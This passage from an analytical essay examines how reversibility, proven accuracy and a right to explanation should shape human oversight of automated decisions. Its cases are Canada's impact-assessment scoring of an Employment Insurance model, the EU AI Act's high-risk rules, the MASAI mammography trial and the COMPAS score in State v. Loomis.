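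This arithmetic limits how much severity and reversibility can affect a system's level. A system that received all 52 impact points and no others would score 31%, which is level II. To reach level III, where a person would have to make the final decision, it would need about 34 more points from the other questions. A system with such serious effects would usually get some of those points, since it would probably use personal data and affect vulnerable people. But two systems that could do equally serious and permanent harm may get different levels because one uses more databases.

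Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in level III. After the deduction it has about 81 points, or 48%, and drops to level II. Consultations, privacy measures and good records can therefore remove the need for a person to make the final decision, even though none of them makes a wrong decision easier to undo. Departments also earn points for some measures that do, such as having a process for challenging decisions and letting staff override the system.

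The instructions for doubtful cases are harder to defend. If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This means that a department that does not know whether it could undo a wrong decision is told to answer as if it could. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports the opposite instruction, since uncertainty is what makes it valuable to avoid irreversible commitments.

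Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how the scoring works in practice. They cover a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. When new information arrives about a claim, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. The department receives about 300,000 of these cases a year, and had over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the cases with no predicted change and send the rest to officers.

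The system scored 30 points and landed in level I.

| Questions about | Points |
|---|---|
| The project | 2 |
| The type of decision | 1 |
| How far the system automates the decision | 2 |
| Whether the effects are reversible | 1 |
| How long the effects last | 1 |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment | 5 |
| Data | 18 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The department answered that the effects were "reversible" and most likely brief, and each answer earned one point. It received four points for using data from several sources and another four for connecting to other computer systems. The points it earned for reducing risk were too few to qualify for the 15% deduction.

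The result was close to the level II boundary. The Secretariat's earlier version of the questionnaire had a maximum of 126 points, so 30 points on that scale is 24%. Three more points would have put the system at 26% and in level II, where the department would have had to get an outside expert's review and explain individual refusals. Slightly worse answers on reversibility and duration could therefore have changed the outcome, even though those two questions carry little weight.

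Asked on the form to justify those answers, the department wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on the cases that matter most. It repeated that paragraph to explain why it expected little effect on rights and on dignity. It did not describe how a claimant would get back money that the model had wrongly denied. Elsewhere in the form, it noted that officers spot-check random cases and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it.

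Those safeguards may miss many errors. The department said the worst case would be a claimant who is entitled to a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. That claimant would see the same payment as before and have no particular reason to ask about it. Level I did not require the department to tell claimants that a system was involved, and the department reported that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. The model identifies claims with no change correctly 90% of the time. If that means one closed case in ten is wrong, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, some paid too much and some too little. An officer could correct any of these errors in minutes, but only after someone found it.

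One assessment can't show how common such weak answers are, but it gives the severity view some support. The department had an interest in calling its decisions reversible, and the scoring didn't penalise it for doing so without evidence. However, it gave no better evidence for its judgments of severity. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Parliament that the directive matched requirements to different types of harm, but that people trying to apply it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca).

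### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act names the uses that count as high-risk, mainly in a list called Annex III, rather than giving each system a score. The list includes the automated examination of visa applications, according to the University of Twente's summary of the law. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products covered by Annex I can also be high-risk. Article 6, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exception depends on the risk of harm and on how much the system influences the decision, not on whether the decision can be reversed.

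Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the Annex III list. A new use must fall within an area already on the list, such as employment or education, and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. The Commission considers reversibility only when it assesses that risk, as one of eleven criteria. The others include the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how much power the institution using the system has over them, whether a person can override the system, and the benefits of the use. The law does not rank or weight the criteria.

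Article 14 requires human oversight of any high-risk use. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

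Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, which makes it less strict than levels III and IV of the Canadian directive. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Article 14 therefore does not stop a high-risk credit system from refusing an applicant without a person's approval, though other provisions give people rights to contest some decisions and to receive an explanation.

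None of these requirements applies yet, because the European Union postponed them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' high-risk systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union explained the delay by saying that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

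The same regulation may narrow Article 14 for some products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where manufacturers can follow existing product safety law instead of certain AI Act requirements, if that law protects people at least as well. The regulation also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 14 does not directly apply. Neither change depends on whether people can undo the harm a product might cause.

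### Whether the EU should limit claims of reversibility

Critics could object that Article 7 makes its reversibility criterion almost useless, because it rules out treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The Commission can only add uses that threaten one of these, so the criterion gives the same result for every serious candidate.

One hypothetical AI system sometimes locks students out of an online course by mistake, and a teacher can let them back in within the hour. Another recommends which migrants to deport. Both affect fundamental rights, so the Commission cannot classify either outcome as easily reversible. On this reading, reversibility doesn't count under the law in the cases where it matters most. Making the lockout quick to undo would not help a developer under this criterion, so the developer would have less reason to spend money on it.

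The wording only stops the Commission from treating these harms as *easily* reversible. The Commission could still consider a harm that is difficult to undo less serious than a permanent one. The other criteria would also distinguish the two systems, since the lockout is much less intense than deportation and a teacher can override it.

The argument for the proviso is that institutions tend to overstate how reversible their decisions are. Without it, a police force could argue that a wrongful arrest is easily reversible because an officer can release the suspect and delete the record. Release ends the detention, but it does not make the arrest lawful or give back the hours the suspect lost. The Canadian assessment also shows that a department can offer little support for a claim of reversibility, even when it knows it must publish its reasons.

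Under Article 7, the Commission decides only whether a whole class of uses belongs on the list. If it adds a use that turns out to be harmless, developers bear unnecessary costs until it removes the use, which the same article allows. If it leaves out a dangerous use, some people may suffer permanent harm before it corrects the mistake. Even the argument for reversibility therefore favours caution about leaving uses off the list, unless the delay from listing a use would deprive people of an important benefit.

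This makes the second answer more convincing for the decision that Article 7 governs. But the proviso would be a poor guide to when a person should step in, because the time available for correction matters to that choice. Article 14 allows for this by requiring oversight to fit the risks and the context. A school could let the software suspend a student's access and have a teacher check within the hour, but an immigration office would need a person to decide before anyone boarded a plane.

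## The view that proven accuracy can excuse opacity, tested on medical diagnosis

Doctors' decisions often have severe and permanent effects, yet doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody can fully explain. In a 2019 essay in the Hastings Center Report, the philosopher Alex John London defended this practice and argued for holding AI to the same standard. On this view, hospitals may use an opaque system if careful tests show that it works better than the alternatives.

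### Why tests can matter more than explanations

London starts from what people expect of experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, and the explanation lets other people hold the engineer to account. Doctors often can't do the same, because they know much less about the causes involved. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

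Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not.

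One could object that a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it to a particular patient, so in that sense her decision isn't opaque. London answers that much clinical judgment is opaque too. Patients often differ from the people in trials, so doctors adjust for age or other illnesses using associations they can't fully put into words. The reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that led to their decisions. A hospital can at least measure a program's error rate and reduce it.

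If an opaque program misses fewer tumours than the best explainable one, a hospital that insists on the explainable one leaves some patients undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". But he also says hospitals should use a system only for the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, and should keep checking it afterwards. The tests should include trials that compare the system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.

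A neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The ranking was correct because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go without intensive care would have endangered those patients. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could understand and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. That is true, but people are more likely to notice that the question has changed if they can see that the model associates asthma with a lower risk of death.

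### What reliability can justify

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people can be justified in trusting a result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps. They doubt that explanations could supply this trust, because the tool that explains an opaque algorithm is itself an algorithm, and a doctor who relies on the tool has to trust that second algorithm instead.

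Durán and Jongsma also argued that a reliable result is not enough to justify acting on it. For example, a doctor may be rightly confident that a man has prostate cancer and still not know whether he would accept the side effects of surgery. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of this argument compelling but thought the gap between justified belief and justified action still gave reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma agreed that how much weight black boxes should have in treatment decisions was an open question.

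The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that hospitals must choose between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she reports that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age. When her team tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions significantly. Rudin also describes a neural network for X-rays that responded to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition.

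Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. London's argument gives no reason to oppose this rule, since patients would get equally accurate diagnoses. Rudin and London disagree mainly about how often the black box is more accurate. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages in analysing images, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Her rule seems right for the cases it covers, and it would make sellers of opaque systems look for an interpretable alternative first.

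If a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model, the choice between them depends on what doctors do with the interpretable model's explanations. Suppose the black box is wrong in 4% of cases and the interpretable model in 6%, and doctors accept all of the black box's answers. The interpretable model then leads to fewer errors only if seeing its reasoning helps doctors catch more than a third of its mistakes without overruling too many correct answers.

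Researchers disagree about whether explanations help this much. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI in diagnosis, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase doctors' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS described also suggests this. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which won't help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

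Doctors can also trust a system too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%. The experiment shows why a hospital needs to test doctors and software together, although it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

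### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested the use of AI in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the image themselves.

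Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines the two reports.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
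|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show only that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and they did.

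This is good evidence for London's view. The manufacturer keeps the software's code secret, yet the trial showed that radiologists could use it to find more cancers. However, radiologists looked at every image and decided whether to clear or recall each woman. They recalled only 39% of the women the software placed in its highest-risk category. The trial also had no group in which radiologists used an interpretable system, so it can't settle the disagreement between London and Rudin.

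The MASAI trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, so other programmes might get different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes two other prospective studies. In one, a radiologist working with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. In the other, in South Korea, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against combining these results with MASAI's because the studies addressed different questions.

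Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't notice the overall pattern, and an explanation with each alert might not have revealed it.

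### Whether reversibility explains the tolerance better

Of the 1,110 women whom radiologists recalled in the AI group, 772 (about 70%) did not have cancer. Screening programmes accept this error rate because a recall leads only to more tests, which can show that the warning was false. The same error rate would be too high to justify surgery, so accuracy alone can't explain why it is acceptable for recalls.

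An autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease was tested in a trial with 900 people. It correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist checked its readings. Such error rates are easier to accept if a positive result leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, who can correct a false positive.

Reversibility does less to explain why hospitals tolerate false reassurance. A woman whose mammogram is wrongly read as clear goes home, and nothing prompts anyone to look again until she has symptoms or her next screening is due. By then the cancer may have spread. Hospitals accept this risk because they compare AI with the available alternatives, as London does. Two radiologists also miss cancers, and in the MASAI trial they missed at least as many.

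Doctors also use evidence from trials to make irreversible choices. Nobody can undo a radical mastectomy, and surgeons learned from trials that most patients didn't need one. A hospital should demand strong evidence before performing a permanent operation, but permanence alone doesn't determine whether to operate.

### How much harm missed diagnoses do

Doctors can revise a diagnosis after a repeat test, a second opinion or a change in the patient's symptoms, but the correction often comes too late. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after doctors miss a dangerous disease or diagnose it late.

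The researchers counted new cases of serious vascular disease, infection and cancer, using hospital discharges from 2012 to 2014 and cancer registries from 2014. They multiplied these counts by rates of error and harm drawn largely from clinical studies. For example, they estimated that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 17.5% of 952,000 strokes a year, and that 94,000 of these patients die or are left disabled. The harms from all three disease groups added up to 603,000. Earlier research suggested that these diseases cause 75.8% of all serious harm from diagnostic error, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

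They estimated that 371,000 of the 795,000 die and 424,000 are disabled. The plausible range for the total is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and counting only each patient's main diagnosis reduces the total to 549,000. The problem is serious even at the lower figures, although nobody knows how many of these people a prompt diagnosis would have saved. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) recall in an editorial that an earlier estimate, of 40,000 to 80,000 deaths a year in hospitals, was a "back-of-the-napkin" calculation.

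By these figures, about 40% of missed or delayed diagnoses in the three disease groups end in death or permanent disability. The share is about 59% for sepsis but only 12% for vascular diseases outside the five most harmful. These shares are rough, partly because the researchers used malpractice claims to compare the severity of harm across diseases. But they suggest that the time available to correct an error depends heavily on the disease, so a hospital can't treat diagnoses in general as reversible.

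The researchers' estimate that doctors miss about 11% of dangerous diseases also supports London's argument. If it is right, rejecting a more accurate system because it is opaque could lead to many deaths.

### Overdiagnosis

Newman-Toker and colleagues left out errors in the other direction, such as overdiagnosis, which means correctly identifying a condition that would probably never have affected the patient's health. For instance, a slow-growing tumour might cause no symptoms before the patient dies of something else. If doctors find and treat it, the patient suffers the harms of treatment without any benefit.

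A pathologist who examines the tissue can identify a false alarm but not overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer is real. After treatment the patient is well, just as she would be if it had saved her life, so she has no reason to complain. Researchers can estimate how common overdiagnosis is by comparing large groups of people, but they can't tell which patients didn't need treatment. The title of *The estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* (2021) gives the range of estimates as "between 0% and over 50%".

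This complicates the results of MASAI. The trial used pathology reports to determine who had cancer, so it counted every overdiagnosed cancer as a success. Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the AI group's 65 extra cancers, and the next round of screening would probably have found many of them in the control group. The rest may be overdiagnosis, but the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

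*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, concludes that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The evidence is less clear. The AI group had 53 more invasive cancers than the control group, and lowest-grade cancers, which tend to grow slowly, accounted for 33 of the difference. But radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues note that none of this increase was in the lowest grade of the main type, though some of it could still be overdiagnosis.

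London asked for trials that measure outcomes important to patients. For overdiagnosis, that would mean following both groups for years to see whether the women who had AI-supported screening live longer or only have more treatment. Until then, radiologists can reasonably use the system to find cancers, but its accuracy doesn't show that every woman with a newly found cancer needs an operation.

### One diagnosis, three decisions

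Suppose an opaque system concludes from a woman's scans that a small growth in her breast is dangerous, but there is a 20% chance that the growth would never harm her. The hospital could pay a specialist $500 to review the case, and the specialist would have a 50% chance of recognising a harmless growth. The earlier formula for prior review gives a different answer for each action the hospital might take. The losses in the table are invented for illustration.

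| Next step | Loss if the growth was harmless | Share recovered later | Harm that review prevents on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another scan | $400 | 0% | $40 |
| A five-year course of a drug | $20,000 | 80% | $400 |
| Removal of the breast | $200,000 | 10% | $18,000 |

The diagnosis and its chance of being wrong are the same in each row, but only the operation justifies the review. The hospital could let the system order the scan by itself and still require a specialist to agree before surgery. The scan needs no review, even though it can't be undone, because the loss is small and the result may correct the diagnosis.

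The drug is a closer call. The 80% reduction in loss shown in the table depends on doctors discovering the mistake early and stopping the treatment. But if the growth is harmless, the woman will stay well and her doctors may conclude that the drug is working. If she then takes it for all five years, none of the loss is avoided, and the review prevents $2,000 of harm, four times its cost. A treatment that doctors can stop at any time is reversible in practice only if they can find out that they should stop it.

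A diagnosis can itself frighten the patient, and it enters a medical record that later doctors may rely on. But most of the harm depends on what people do or don't do next. If the system had called the growth harmless, the hospital might have sent the woman home, and that decision could have been the hardest to reverse.

Accuracy still affects how much review the operation needs. If the system were wrong in only one case in 200, a review would prevent $450 of harm on average, slightly less than it costs. So proven accuracy could in principle justify relying on an opaque system, even for an irreversible act. But to prove an error rate that low, researchers would have to know how many of the growths would have stayed harmless if left alone, and they can't learn that from women whose growths surgeons have removed.

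## The view that reasons are owed whatever can be undone, tested on criminal sentencing

Some philosophers think that institutions people can't avoid owe them reasons for decisions that shape their lives, even when those decisions are correct or easy to undo. In their view, whether people can avoid the institution matters more than accuracy or reversibility. A patient who distrusts a diagnosis can usually ask another doctor or refuse the treatment, but a defendant can't refuse a prison sentence. Criminal sentencing is a hard test of this view because American judges have consulted risk scores that a private company calculates using a secret method.

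### Why institutions might owe people reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts with Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*. The authorities arrest and execute him without telling him the charge. He can't contest the verdict, and he couldn't have avoided it by obeying the law, because he never learned what the law required. Vredenburgh says he lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in an institution's rules, plan one's behaviour around them, and hold officials to account for mistakes and unfairness.

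Easy reversal helps mainly with mistakes. Suppose a city's software suspends driving licences by a secret rule, and a clerk restores any licence within an hour on request. Few drivers suffer lasting harm, but drivers still can't learn how to avoid the next suspension or argue that the rule is bad. Vaassen makes a similar point about accuracy. Even if an algorithm were reliable and unbiased, and people could have its results double-checked, they still wouldn't know how to influence decisions their plans depend on.

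The argument is strongest for punishment. Vredenburgh notes that, on most accounts, punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to avoid it by following the rules. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar, that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge it. If he is right, courts owe the public an explanation even when the defendant doesn't want one.

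Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, argue that people can have a claim even to information they cannot use. One of their examples is Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her severely injured son Mikhail to move in with her. Her apartment complex screened him with a program that reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details, even to the manager. The complex turned him down, although he had never been convicted of a crime. Arroyo could have contested the refusal if she had known the details, but Rubel, Castro and Pham think she deserved to know them even once it was too late to do so, because people need to understand what happens to them in order to direct their own lives. Under the earlier formula for weighing explanations against remedies, such an explanation has no value because it prevents no harm.

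This claim covers only important parts of life, so it doesn't apply to music recommendations or the routes a map suggests. Other considerations can also outweigh it. On this view, then, whether reasons are owed still depends on the stakes, but not on whether anyone can undo the decision.

Vredenburgh accepts that a right to explanation exists only if institutions can provide explanations without too great a burden. She argues that they need only state the general rule and why it is appropriate, in reply to the possible objection that simple explanations are useless and detailed ones too burdensome. For example, an Australian program for detecting welfare fraud calculated debts as if people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. A fruit picker who learned this could see the mistake at once, without reading any code.

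The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation* argues instead that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. That dispute matters less for sentencing, because courts already expect judges to explain their decisions. The harder problem arises when a judge's explanation refers to a score that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

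### The secret score in State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) dealt with this problem. In February 2013 a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun into a house in La Crosse. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis was the driver. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped three charges that were more serious, but the terms let the judge consider them at sentencing.

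Officials gave the judge a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing a violent crime. All three ratings were high. Such scores compare a person with groups of similar offenders and do not measure an individual's chance of reoffending. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even without a violent offence.

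The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. The two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He could see the scores and the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). But Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighted the answers. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected to being judged as a member of a group and to the use of his sex in the scores.

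The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand. It reasoned that Loomis could correct any wrong answers and offer other evidence against the scores, and that taking sex into account made the forecasts more accurate. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

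The court also required any background report that includes a COMPAS score to warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The report also had to state that the corrections department used COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

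These restrictions are hard to apply together. The court let judges use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, so a defendant may go to prison because his score was too high for diversion. It is also hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed the restrictions. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". If that is right, the score did little to protect the public, but if the score did lengthen the sentence, Loomis lost some of his liberty because of a calculation he couldn't examine.

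Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Over her dissent, they had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Future judges would learn from the warnings that they didn't know how the score worked, but the warnings gave defendants no way to find out.

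Other states besides Wisconsin were using such tools when the court ruled. Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and Washington required it where a report was available. Indiana's supreme court had encouraged their use.

### What secrecy can hide

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give another reason to distrust secret methods. The people who build and run decision systems are supposed to serve the public but also have their own interests. They may prefer a cheap or biased system and use secrecy to conceal its faults. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think courts and regulators should examine the usual excuses for secrecy rather than accept them.

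One excuse for withholding reasons is that people would game the system. This is a serious risk only if they can easily change something that improves their score without making them more deserving of it. COMPAS relied largely on criminal history, which defendants can't change. It also made some use of things they can change, such as drug abuse, but a defendant who gave up drugs to get a lower score would be doing what the court wanted.

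Another excuse for secrecy is that competitors would copy the method. Cofone and Strandburg reply that when a government pays a company to design a system to order, the price already covers the cost of inventing it. The excuse is stronger for a ready-made product, which COMPAS appears to have been, since New York and California also used it. But even then, a company can often describe its training data and main design choices without revealing enough for competitors to copy the product, and it can disclose more to an auditor than to the public.

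They would decide when to demand more disclosure by looking at a system's errors. If mistakes fall much more heavily on one social group, or mostly in one direction, the decision-maker should have to justify the pattern or reveal more. They call this a presumption that the decision-maker can rebut, and COMPAS shows why. The Wisconsin court cited the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to overestimate the risk of black defendants than of white defendants. According to Rubel, Castro and Pham, Northpointe replied that people in the same risk category reoffended at the same rates whatever their race.

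Both could be right. Suppose that in each of two groups of 125 people, 80% of those a program labels high-risk reoffend, and 20% of those it labels low-risk do. The labels are then equally informative for both groups. In the first group, the program labels 100 people high-risk and 25 low-risk. Of the 40 who do not reoffend, 20 (50%) were wrongly labeled high-risk. In the second group, it labels 25 people high-risk and 100 low-risk. Of the 85 who do not reoffend, only 5 (6%) were wrongly labeled high-risk.

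Unequal errors therefore don't prove that a company was careless or biased. But they need explaining, and the company is better placed to explain them than a defendant who has seen only three bars on a chart.

### How much of a sentence an appeal can undo

Suppose a court gives a defendant 12 months in prison when the right sentence was probation, and the defendant wins an appeal after nine months. If the defendant has been in prison all that time and would otherwise have served the full term, the appeal spares the defendant three months in prison, so the recovered share, r in the earlier formula, is 25%. If the defendant was due for release after six months, the appeal saves no prison time.

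The same nine-month wait looks less serious in a ten-year sentence, where a successful appeal would recover 92.5% of the prison time, but the defendant has still lost nine months. If only one in five people wrongly given the 12-month term won such an appeal, the average share recovered across all of them would be 5%. A court can raise that share by releasing people while they wait, but it then risks releasing someone whose original sentence was right.

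Loomis's case took longer than nine months. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled more than three years after the shooting and almost ten months after the court of appeals had referred the case to it. A win would only have given him another sentencing hearing.

English courts have delays too. According to New Law Journal's *Criminal appeals* (2024), Lord Justice Holroyde, then vice-president of the Court of Appeal's criminal division, regretted the lack of progress on its backlog and wrote that many cases had already been long delayed. Among people seeking to appeal against convictions, the share without a lawyer had risen from a third to 40%. Not having a lawyer makes it harder to use a right of appeal, and Holroyde said the increase also strained the court's resources.

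People who have lost an ordinary appeal can apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts. It received 1,541 applications in 2024–25. That year the courts heard 27 appeals that it had referred and allowed 18. Two-thirds is a high success rate, but the commission refers only cases where it finds important new evidence or argument. Most of the 27 appellants had applied in earlier years, so dividing 27 by 1,541 doesn't give an applicant's chances of a referral, but evidently few applicants get one.

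In the United States, the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* lists 147 people exonerated in 2024. In 48 of those cases, the defence lawyer's work had been inadequate. The 147 had lost an average of 13.5 years each, 1,980 in total, according to MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025). The count for 2025 stood at 97 in April 2026 and will probably rise as researchers find more cases. Sandra Hemme served one of the longest terms, spending 43 years in custody for a murder in Missouri before her exoneration in December 2024 (Innocence Project, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025).

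These averages cover only the wrongful convictions that somebody discovered, so they can't show how long a typical one lasts. They also concern guilt, which a DNA test or a new witness can disprove years later. A guilty person who serves extra time because of an exaggerated risk score has no comparable way to prove the mistake.

### Errors that nobody can observe

If a court releases someone as low-risk and that person commits another crime, the forecast was clearly wrong. But nobody finds out what a person imprisoned as high-risk would have done outside. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. A defendant can't get around it by behaving well in prison, since that proves little about how they would behave at home.

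Following prisoners after their release doesn't solve the problem either. They are older by then, and prison may have changed them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted the American Bar Association's warning that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if they are held with more dangerous ones. Someone wrongly scored as high-risk could therefore reoffend because of the sentence the score helped to produce, which would make the score seem correct.

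Researchers can test scores on people whom courts did not imprison. A New York State study of people on probation found that COMPAS's general recidivism scale was 71% accurate. But judges choose people for probation partly because those people seem safe, so the scale might be more or less accurate for people they send to prison.

Comparing judges can help estimate how many people are imprisoned who would not have reoffended. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges each sentence 100 similar offenders. The stricter judge releases 60, of whom 15 reoffend, and the more lenient one releases 80, of whom 23 reoffend. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict one did, the additional 20 people account for 8 of the reoffenders. The strict judge therefore imprisoned about 12 people who would not have reoffended. The comparison can't identify those 12, just as studies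 of overdiagnosis can't identify the patients who didn't need treatment. It also doesn't cover the people both judges would imprison.

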